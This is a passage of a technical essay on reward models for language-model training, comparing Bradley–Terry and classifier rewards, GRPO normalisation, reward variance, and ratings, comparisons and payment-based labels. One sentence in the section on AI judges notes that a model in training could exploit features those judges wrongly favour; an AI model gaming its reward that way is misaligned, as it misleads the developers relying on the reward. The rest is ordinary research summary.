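The experiments compare the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier. The classifier treats each comparison as two separate examples, the response that won and the one that lost, and learns to tell winners from losers. The reward is its log odds that a response is a winner. Any standard classification method works, including decision trees, because the model no longer has to process the two responses as a pair. But the classifier does not supply the prompt offset. Every prompt contributes one winner and one loser, so the labels do not favour a higher average score for a prompt whose responses are all excellent.

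More than 12,000 runs covered six base models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example answers. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model simulated the annotator, and the researchers varied its error rate from 5% to 38% and the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000. For each test prompt, each new reward model then picked the response it scored highest out of 500, and the simulated annotator's score measured the quality of that response.

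The classifiers generally did better, and their lead grew as the labels got worse. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. On the estimate above, about 16% of the InstructGPT contractors' labels would go against the majority, which is in the range where the classifiers generally did better.

Comparing responses to different prompts improved the results further. Two responses by the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators are likely to mislabel them. Sun and colleagues calculate that annotators of a given skill would label 67.5% of pairs correctly at one level of variation in quality, and 77.8% if the variation doubled. Pairing responses across prompts increases the variation. The benefit was largest when the two responses to each prompt were the middle-ranked of ten, and smaller when they were the best and worst.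 Randomly chosen pairs, the only kind available without a reward model, resembled the middle-ranked ones. Shen and colleagues also found that cross-prompt comparisons made labelling more efficient.

Such comparisons would also link prompts and so help determine the offset, but people may not be able to make them. A person would have to judge whether a sonnet answers its request better than a piece of tax advice answers its own, while a simulated annotator only has to compare two numbers. The simulation made these comparisons no harder than ordinary ones. If the simulated annotator was itself trained on ordinary comparisons, as most reward models are, its offsets between prompts were also partly arbitrary.

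The runs are good evidence that a reward model can do without the logistic assumption when it is used to pick the best of several responses. They provide no evidence about uses that depend on the size of the gap between responses, because gap size doesn't affect best-of-500 selection. Information about gap sizes could still improve selection indirectly. Mistaking a dreadful answer for an excellent one is worse than confusing two good ones, and training with a loss that gives wide gaps more weight might make the worse mistake less likely.

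### What each use takes from the reward

| Use of the reward | What it depends on | What can change without effect |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The order within each prompt | Gap sizes and prompt offsets |
| Training with a KL penalty | The size of gaps within each prompt, on a scale common to all prompts | Prompt offsets |
| GRPO, which divides by each prompt's spread | The relative spacing of scores within each prompt (with two responses, only their order) | Prompt offsets and the width of each prompt's spread |
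| Pooled selection | The order across all prompts, including offsets | Gap sizes, if one increasing transformation applies to every prompt |
| Choosing training prompts by reward variance | The width of each prompt's spread | Prompt offsets |

Best-of-n is the clearest case where a ranking is enough. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks responses perfectly is always optimal for best-of-n. The spread of scores can differ between prompts without affecting the result. Reward collapse also does no harm unless it produces ties for the highest score.

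Reinforcement learning usually trades reward against a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the language model as it was before this stage. The objective for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The standard solution is $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. For two responses, training therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between their rewards.

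Two rewards can rank responses in the same order and still produce models that behave quite differently. With a penalty of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.8 between two responses multiplies the odds of the better one by about 2,980, while a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by 2.7. Suppose the reference model writes the better response one thousandth as often as the worse one. After training, the model writes the better response about three times as often as the worse one if the gap is 0.8, but still writes the worse one about 370 times as often if the gap is 0.1.

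Training with a KL penalty requires rewards to share a common scale across prompts, but not a common level. Adding the same offset to every reward on one prompt changes nothing, because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor. Doubling all the reward gaps on one prompt has the same effect as halving the penalty there.

Reward collapse does the most damage when the reward is used for training. If a collapsed model scores four short stories 1, 1, 0 and 0, training with a KL penalty of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the second story against the third by about 22,000. With scores of 1, 0.68, 0.32 and 0, the factor is about 37. If the two stories are almost equally good, both factors are too high, and a better reward model would give the stories almost the same score.

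Pooled selection keeps the highest-scoring responses from many prompts, so the offset determines which prompts they come from. *Poolwise* found that removing an estimated offset lowered the quality of the selected responses, which suggests that reward models learn something useful about the offset.

The last row of the table is about choosing prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that favour prompts on which a model's attempts receive varied rewards, since the model learns nothing from a prompt on which they all score the same. These methods treat the width of the spread as a property of the prompt. A collapsed reward model would give all prompts the same width, leaving no basis for choosing between them.

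### Dividing by the spread within a prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular training algorithm, especially for reasoning. The language model answers each prompt several times, and the algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which says how strongly to encourage or discourage that response. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the formula as

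$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Subtracting the mean removes the prompt offset. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the width of the spread.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between rewards. Two responses with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Rewards of 0.55 and 0.45 have a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives the same advantages. A reward model might have given the second pair close scores because the difference between the responses hardly mattered, and GRPO discards that information.

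Larger groups preserve more of the reward's information. In the earlier example of eight answers about New Zealand's capital, seven of them correct, rewards of 1 and 0 give each correct answer an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. A collapsed model that split the answers into four with a high reward and four with a low one would give three of the correct answers −1, the same as the wrong one. The shape of the reward distribution for each prompt therefore still matters under GRPO. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that standardising does not generally cancel non-linear transformations of continuous rewards. It adds that a scaling of the rewards survives if the algorithm subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

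A prompt-dependent reward can change the shape, width or level of the spread of rewards, but only the shape affects GRPO's advantages. A training experiment on prompt-aware utilities would need groups of more than two responses. To test whether story prompts should have narrower spreads than factual ones, it would also have to omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Otherwise, the two reward models would produce identical advantages on any prompt where their rewards differed only in width.

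An established variant of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, drops the division. Bay and Yearick work out the difference for rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under GRPO, the update for a prompt with one correct answer out of eight has 66% of the weight of the update for a prompt with four correct, compared with 44% under Dr. GRPO. The division therefore shifts weight towards prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model. On Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems with known success rates, the division raised the share of training signal from such prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. Neither algorithm learns anything from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which they estimate make up 44% of groups of eight on that dataset. A third variant, DAPO, discards those groups.

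Even so, there is a reason to divide by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that the variance of these rewards limits how sharply the training objective can curve. Dividing by the standard deviation makes training take smaller steps where the curve is sharp and larger ones where it is gentle, which speeds up training under their assumptions. On the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, this beat both no division and division by a common factor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At 7 billion parameters, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little difference between variants in a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on GSM8K.

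These experiments used rewards of 0 and 1, so every correct answer is worth the same and the spread of the rewards depends only on how often the model succeeds. Dividing by the spread loses no information about how much better one response is than another, but it can lose that information when the rewards come from a learned reward model.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows how dividing by the standard deviation within each group can erase differences in the size of rewards. A language model recommended items, and its reward was the share of people who had named a recommended item. If one list in a group of eight contains an item that one person in 40 named, and the other seven contain no named items, that list gets an advantage of 2.65. It would get the same advantage if all 40 people had named the item. In one run with Llama-3.2-3B, training with this scaling diverged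 after about 850 steps. Scaling by the standard deviation over a whole batch of prompts would preserve such differences, and training with it kept improving. But dividing within each group helped in a run with a 2-billion-parameter model and a control on list length, so the divergence was a worst case rather than the usual result.

### Why equally accurate reward models teach at different speeds

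The size of the gaps between rewards also affects how fast a language model learns. Razin and colleagues analyse this through reward variance, the variance of the rewards over the responses that the model currently tends to write to a prompt. For example, if a model writes two responses equally often and learns by taking small gradient steps to raise its expected reward, with no penalty and no division of rewards by their spread, the slope is a quarter of the gap between the two rewards. A reward model that scores the responses 0.9 and 0.1 and another that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 both get the order right, but learning starts 40 times as fast with the first.

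Their first theorem generalises this to language models with a KL penalty. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum tenfold. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. A second theorem, for a simplified model with a separate adjustable parameter for each response, shows that training with a reward model that orders every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate reward model in that proof succeeds because it scores one good response much higher than all the others.

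A developer can make up for uniformly small gaps between rewards by multiplying all the rewards or taking larger training steps. Razin and colleagues therefore put the reward models in their experiments on a common scale. Reward models on the same scale can still differ in how well they separate the responses that a particular language model is likely to write. A reward model that distinguishes excellent answers from gibberish may give almost equal scores to the middling answers of a language model that writes neither.

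They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. They also trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, each with a different proportion of responses written by Pythia. A sixth kept ArmoRM's order exactly but shrank the gaps between scores. The table shows three of the six beside ArmoRM, with accuracy on Pythia's own responses.

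| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.63 | 66% |
| Reward model trained on none of them | 0.31 | 59% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed gaps | 0.11 | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. Across the reward sources, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward sources, one of them built to have low variance, so the exact figures mean little. The squeezed version's slower progress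 is more persuasive evidence, because it ordered responses perfectly and the models that outperformed it did not.

High variance does not make up for low accuracy. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in true reward. The best reward model also differed between language models, so a single accuracy ranking cannot identify the best one for each.

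Combining several scores into one can also reduce the variance. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) measured rewards for groups of 16 responses by Qwen3-4B. A single score combining all criteria had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.20 for the instruction-following criteria alone. This is partly because an average of scores that do not move together varies less than each of them. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would restore the overall spread, but not the distinctions between responses that averaging cancelled out.

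More accurate reward gaps do not always make training faster. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Princeton, studies a small model choosing among responses with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. If the model starts out much more likely to pick the 0.8 response than the best one, it concentrates on the 0.8 response and stalls there. If that response's reward is lowered to −1, the reward is less accurate, but the model moves straight to the best response. Conversely, raising a bad response's reward to a middling value can slow training even if the best response still scores highest.

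They used this idea to adjust the usual accuracy measure so that it no longer counts a misordered pair when the wrongly favoured response still scores below the language model's average. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4.

The same effect can make partial credit harmful. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other a full point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at first, the model sometimes learned only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards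 tended to work well.

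## What people can tell us beyond which response is better

Training with a KL penalty requires reward differences to be on the same scale across prompts. Ordinary comparisons don't provide that scale, so labelers would have to give more information. Christiano and colleagues found that people were more consistent at comparing than at scoring, but they did not measure the difference. Later studies measured it by collecting judgements of the same items in both formats.

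### Ratings and comparisons of the same items

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses by Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated each response from 1 to 7 on its own. Another group of 13 saw both responses and picked the better one or called a tie. The researchers pooled three people's judgements per item and converted the ratings into rankings, so a response rated 5 ranked above one rated 4. The ratings and comparisons matched on only 40.6% of the pairs.

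The higher-rated response lost the direct comparison in only 14.2% of pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and ties were more common in the ratings. About 80% of responses scored above 4 out of 7, which left little room to separate them.

Much of this disagreement is probably ordinary noise. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth annotator's comparisons with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. On the same scoring, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time, while random labels in the same proportions would agree about 56%. Changing the format therefore made about as much difference as changing the annotator. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because three people's pooled judgement should be steadier than one person's, so the format may still have had some effect.

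Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had fifteen experts both rate and compare Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The 150 paintings fell into three categories, with five experts for each. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 and compared about half of the possible pairs within each category. They agreed more when comparing than when rating, with a Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings) of 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. The gap tended to be wider on subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

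The comparisons took far more work (45,900 judgements against 3,750 ratings), although the paper reports that they kept their advantage when both formats had equal numbers of judgements. Comparisons within a category cannot show whether a good landscape is as good as a good figure painting, so Zhao and colleagues set a common scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. With these anchors, two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, against 0.28 without them. A few rated responses per prompt could fix the prompt offset in the same way.

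People can also give detailed feedback while comparing. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), Song, Riley and colleagues had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three formats. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees.

| Format | Agreement, Chinese–English | Agreement, English–German | Ties |
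|---|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% and 7% |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% and 12% |
| Only choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% and 16% |

Asking translators only to choose the better translation improved agreement very little. Having them mark errors in both translations side by side produced the most agreement, even though it takes more work than choosing. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, the translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 68% of the time if they saw them together. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the separate marking took place in 2023 and the rest in 2024. Still, the results suggest that comparison helps largely because the labeler sees both items, and that a labeler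 who sees both can report more than which one is better.

Only choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors separately and was nearly as good for ranking whole translation systems. All three formats ordered the five pairs of Chinese–English systems the same way. One English–German pair switched places, but the difference was not statistically significant.

On simple tasks, comparisons may not save time over ratings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants needed about 10 seconds to rate a caption, much of it spent reading, and comparisons were not significantly faster. Chatbot responses take longer to read than captions, so once a labeler has read two of them, answering one more question about the pair should add little to the total time.

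### How the format affects which model wins

Bansal and colleagues also trained two reward models on feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo, one on ratings and one on comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged these picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared the responses directly, plain Alpaca won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's picks won 39.2%, and the comparisons model's picks won 45.1%. When people rated the responses separately, the ratings model's picks improved on plain Alpaca by 5.0 points and the comparisons model's by 4.3.

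Evaluation by comparisons favoured the model trained on comparisons, but evaluation by ratings could not separate the two models. Their win rates under ratings differed by 0.7 points, which is too small to distinguish them because a win rate measured on 553 instructions has a standard error of about 2 points. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that each evaluation format favours the model trained on that format. The model trained on comparisons also had more data to learn from, because GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied 46,500 comparisons and only 24,600 ratings.

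Ratings have some advantages when language models do the judging. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their scores for two sets of responses differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and neither difference was statistically significant. Both models still picked winners when they compared the responses. On many questions with almost equal scores, the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

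In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied features that AI judges favor but that don't make a response better. These features reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts, compared with 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. A model in training could exploit this weakness, so the argument that comparisons are more reliable depends on the labelers being human.

People also find it hard to choose between two responses when both are good. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had 20 graduate students compare responses to 50 questions. Their choices were often inconsistent, particularly on the harder questions, and sometimes circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A).

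### Asking how much better

Developers can simply ask people how much better one response is than another. According to Lambert, the most common way of collecting preferences already does this, for example with a five-point scale for comparing A and B, and some early projects used an eight-point scale. Developers who then train only on which response was preferred discard the information about how strong the preference was.

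There is weak evidence that these labels reflect how stable a preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called one much better (74%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (59%). The difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

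*ResponseRank* tested whether such labels improve a reward model. Its method sorts each annotator's comparisons by strength, without comparing strengths across annotators, and trains the reward model to put wider gaps between the two responses' rewards when the preference is stronger. On the MultiPref dataset, where annotators marked each preference as slight or clear, the method scored 0.6 points higher on RewardBench 2 than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

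A deeper doubt is whether people have a stable strength of preference to report, since someone can tick "much better" without one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion, or construct a preference on the spot from the context. They say this is common for the value judgements that matter most for AI alignment.

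### The limit of choices made one prompt at a time

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to ask people how strongly they prefer a response anyway. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has better spelling and style on two others. B wins on two of the three prompts, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement 0.2, A is much the better model.

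They prove that no algorithm that learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models, however many comparisons it receives.

The proof takes two models that differ on two prompts. $\pi_1$ responds better to $x_1$, and $\pi_2$ responds better to $x_2$. One developer cares more about $x_1$ and prefers $\pi_1$ overall, while another cares more about $x_2$ and prefers $\pi_2$. Both agree on the better response to each prompt, so their comparisons produce identical datasets. The algorithm must return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less.

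Whitfill and Slocum also work out how much of the reward the choice between models depends on. Under standard assumptions about rational preference, two rewards $r$ and $r'$ rank all models identically if and only if

$$r(x,y) = a\,r'(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

The prompt offset $b(x)$ can be anything, but the scale $a$ must be the same for every prompt, as in training with a KL penalty.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that an algorithm must sometimes fail but not how often. If one available model gave the best response to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to find it, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training involves trade-offs. When they trained a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss on 27 of 100 validation examples ended higher than it began. Mislabelled pairs could also have this effect.

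The theorem also assumes that each pair of responses has a single, noise-free verdict. If people judged the same pair repeatedly, how often they agreed would give some information about how much better one response is. Whitfill and Slocum reply that agreement is the wrong measure, because nearly everyone would reject both an obvious misspelling and dangerous medical advice, even though the medical advice is far worse.

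Labelers could supply the missing information without giving numbers if they were asked to compare improvements across several prompts. For example, if a labeler prefers the medical correction to both stylistic improvements together, that ranking is enough to choose between the two models. *ResponseRank* relies on the same idea when it orders comparisons by strength.

### Payment as a common scale

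Whitfill and Slocum ask labelers for a number, the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Economists call this willingness to pay and have long used it to value goods that have no market price. Money provides a scale on which a \$5 improvement is worth five \$1 improvements, whereas a rating of 5 doesn't mean five times as good as a rating of 1. If $w_i$ is the stated payment for moving from response $y_i$ to response $y_i'$, the reward model minimises

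$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2.$$

For a single pair, the error is zero when the reward gap equals the payment, so minimizing it does not keep widening the gap as the Bradley–Terry loss does. The argument for reward collapse no longer applies either, because the payments put different numbers into each prompt's part of the sum. The prompt offset still cancels. Whitfill and Slocum prove that the method always finds the most preferred model when data is unlimited and payments are accurate.

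Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They informally estimated that naming an amount made each label take 6–10% longer. In one pair with a high value (6.34), on common data structures, the worse response was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A pair with a low value (0.13) had two accurate explanations of "nuclear family", one more formal and informative than the other.

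The labelers didn't actually pay the amounts they named, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research finding that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly. Only the ratios between amounts matter, so overstating every amount by the same factor would do no harm. It would be a problem if labelers exaggerated some kinds of improvement more than others, for instance by naming large sums for safety because it sounds important.

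People also value money differently, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. This works well if all labelers see a similar mix of prompts. If one labeler got mostly medical questions and another mostly spelling corrections, the division would make a typical medical correction count as much as a typical spelling correction, which is the mistake the method is meant to prevent. Each training example has only one labeler, so nobody else's amount can correct an error. On a small separate set, agreement among labelers was about 67%.

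The paper also presents the distribution of payments as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because the distribution is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. This argument is weak because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two responses, and makes no assumption about how the gap between responses varies from one pair to another.

### Three experiments with payments

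All three experiments compare DPO, which learns only from the order of the responses, with cardinal DPO (CDPO), a version that fits the payments by squared error. Both methods adjust the language model directly, so the results are only indirect evidence about separate reward models.

In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which whole model was better. Labelers gave their choice and their payment for each prompt, then chose between the models. CDPO favoured the labeler's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16. (Both counted as right when the labeler liked the models equally.)

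This is the clearest evidence that stated payments contain information that choices lack. But the order alone was enough in five out of six cases, so the failure the theorem describes was uncommon here. The same person also supplied both the payments and the final verdict, so the result doesn't show whether payments from different people can be combined. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, so the effect may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

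The second experiment replaced people with a reward model that scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. CDPO learned from the exact gap between the two scores, while DPO learned only which score was higher. Both methods trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model. On 1,000 new prompts, the CDPO model's average reward was 50% higher than the DPO model's, on a scale where the starting model scored zero. CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000.

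Whitfill and Slocum infer that CDPO would win even with a tenth of the data. That inference applies to labels without errors, but human payments contain many errors. The reward model that supplied the labels also judged the results. The experiment therefore shows how much exact gaps could help, and labels from people could help at most that much.

The third experiment used the human payments to train the same language model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the CDPO model won 5.9% of its contests against GPT-4, while the DPO model won 3.8%. That is 55% more wins, but only about two more per hundred contests, and the paper gives no margin of error.

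The other results depend heavily on $\beta$, a setting that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The table shows how often each model favoured the response the labeler preferred, on examples held out from training. In the weighted columns, examples with larger payments count more.

| $\beta$ | DPO | CDPO | DPO, weighted | CDPO, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
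| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

CDPO was never behind DPO overall, and its lead grew when the weights reflected payments, as expected if it concentrates on the pairs that matter most to labelers. At the main setting of 0.1, DPO led by 66.7% to 55.6% on pairs that differed mainly in style, while CDPO led by 47.2% to 44.8% on pairs that differed in substance. But several of these figures are at or below the 50% that guessing would give, so neither model had learned the labelers' preferences well. A stronger test would need a DPO model that clearly beats chance, more labelers, and judges who had no part in the labeling.

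### Response times and agreement

Labelers also reveal the strength of their preferences without being asked, since people tend to decide faster when they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence for the first option builds up at an average speed $v$, the difference in value between the options, plus random noise. The person chooses the first option if the total reaches $b$ and the second if it reaches $-b$, whichever happens first. Ignoring the time taken, the probability of choosing the first option is $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

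Response times matter when people's preferences differ. Suppose $b$ is 1, and 60 of 100 labelers prefer A with a strength of 1, while the other 40 prefer B with a strength of 3. On average B is better by 0.6, but A gets about 53% of the choices. The labelers who prefer B decide in an average of 0.33 time units and the others in 0.76, so the times indicate which group has the stronger preference. Echenique and colleagues prove that weighting each choice by a function of its response time recovers the average preference, even if every labeler is anonymous and makes only one choice. They assume that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. The method worked on simulated data and on a real dataset of choices between payments at different times. An estimate from choices alone stayed biased no matter how much data was used.

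Standard language-model preference datasets don't record response times. MultiPref does, but using them did not help in the *ResponseRank* experiments, even though the method compared times only within the same annotator. One likely reason is that annotators also had to grade the strength of each preference and justify it, which lengthened the recorded times. Reading two long responses also takes time, even when the choice is easy.

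Agreement between annotators worked better. Four people labeled each MultiPref pair, and training the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the annotators agreed raised its RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. The model trained this way matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs. But this method avoids extra labeling only if the dataset already has several labels per pair. A developer starting a new dataset could instead use the same four labels on four different pairs.

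## Ratings against comparisons on the same data

Rating and comparison datasets usually differ in their prompts, responses and annotators as well as their labels, so we cannot tell from the benchmark scores of reward models trained on them which kind of label is more useful. A fair test needs people to label the same responses both ways. NVIDIA released a dataset labeled this way in October 2024, and several later experiments have reused it.

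### One set of responses, two kinds of label

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons to HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Annotators saw both responses, rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, and then chose one as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. For most pairs, three to five people gave usable labels.

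Annotators agreed moderately at first on the direction and strength of preference, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489. This measure is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more heavily. The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those labels were still far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. Because the filtering removed disagreements, along with about a third of the pairs, the higher figure does not show that people compare more reliably than they rate.

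The two kinds of label largely matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Bansal and colleagues had found much less agreement between formats, but they used separate groups of annotators, while here the same people gave both labels, one straight after the other. The dataset is therefore better suited to testing what each label records than to testing how the format changes people's judgement.

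When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons can separate responses more finely than a five-point scale. But some of these preferences may only reflect the instructions, which told annotators to choose the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied.

### Four losses

A regression reward model learns to predict the rating $h$ of a single response by minimising $(r(x,y) - h)^2$. Comparisons with strengths allow several losses. Let $\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ be the reward gap between the preferred response and the other one, and let $m$ be 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. Wang and colleagues tested three:

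$$L_{\text{regular}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

The first is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The second comes from Meta's Llama 2 and requires a wider gap when the preference is stronger. Wang and colleagues introduced the third, which has the same effect as repeating a pair $m$ times in the dataset.

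The table gives the loss at three reward gaps for a pair labelled "much better", where $m$ is 3. The slope, in brackets, shows how hard training pushes to widen the gap.

| Current gap | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right order, wide gap) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |
| 1 (right order, narrow gap) | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| −3 (wrong order) | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |

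The margin loss keeps pushing on a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide gap, but it pushes only slightly harder than the regular loss on a badly misordered pair. The scaled loss pushes three times as hard as the regular loss at every gap, so it concentrates on serious mistakes. Wang and colleagues add that annotators probably make more errors on slight preferences, which the scaled loss weights least.

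The margin and scaled losses can even favour different responses. Suppose 100 people judge the same pair, and 60 find A slightly better while 40 find B much better. Minimising the regular loss gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. The margin loss uses the strength labels, but the gap barely changes, to 0.40. The scaled loss counts each judgement for B three times, which gives B a reward 0.69 higher than A's.

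When a pair has a single label, the margin and scaled losses, like the regular loss, do not determine the size of the gap between the two responses' rewards. The regression loss does, because the best-fitting rewards equal the ratings, so ratings of 4 and 2 give a gap of 2.

### The results on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss and scored the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse response. The overall score averages the accuracies in four categories. In one of these, Chat-Hard, the model has to tell good responses from great ones.

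| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression, then regular | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Regression, then margin | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 85.7 |

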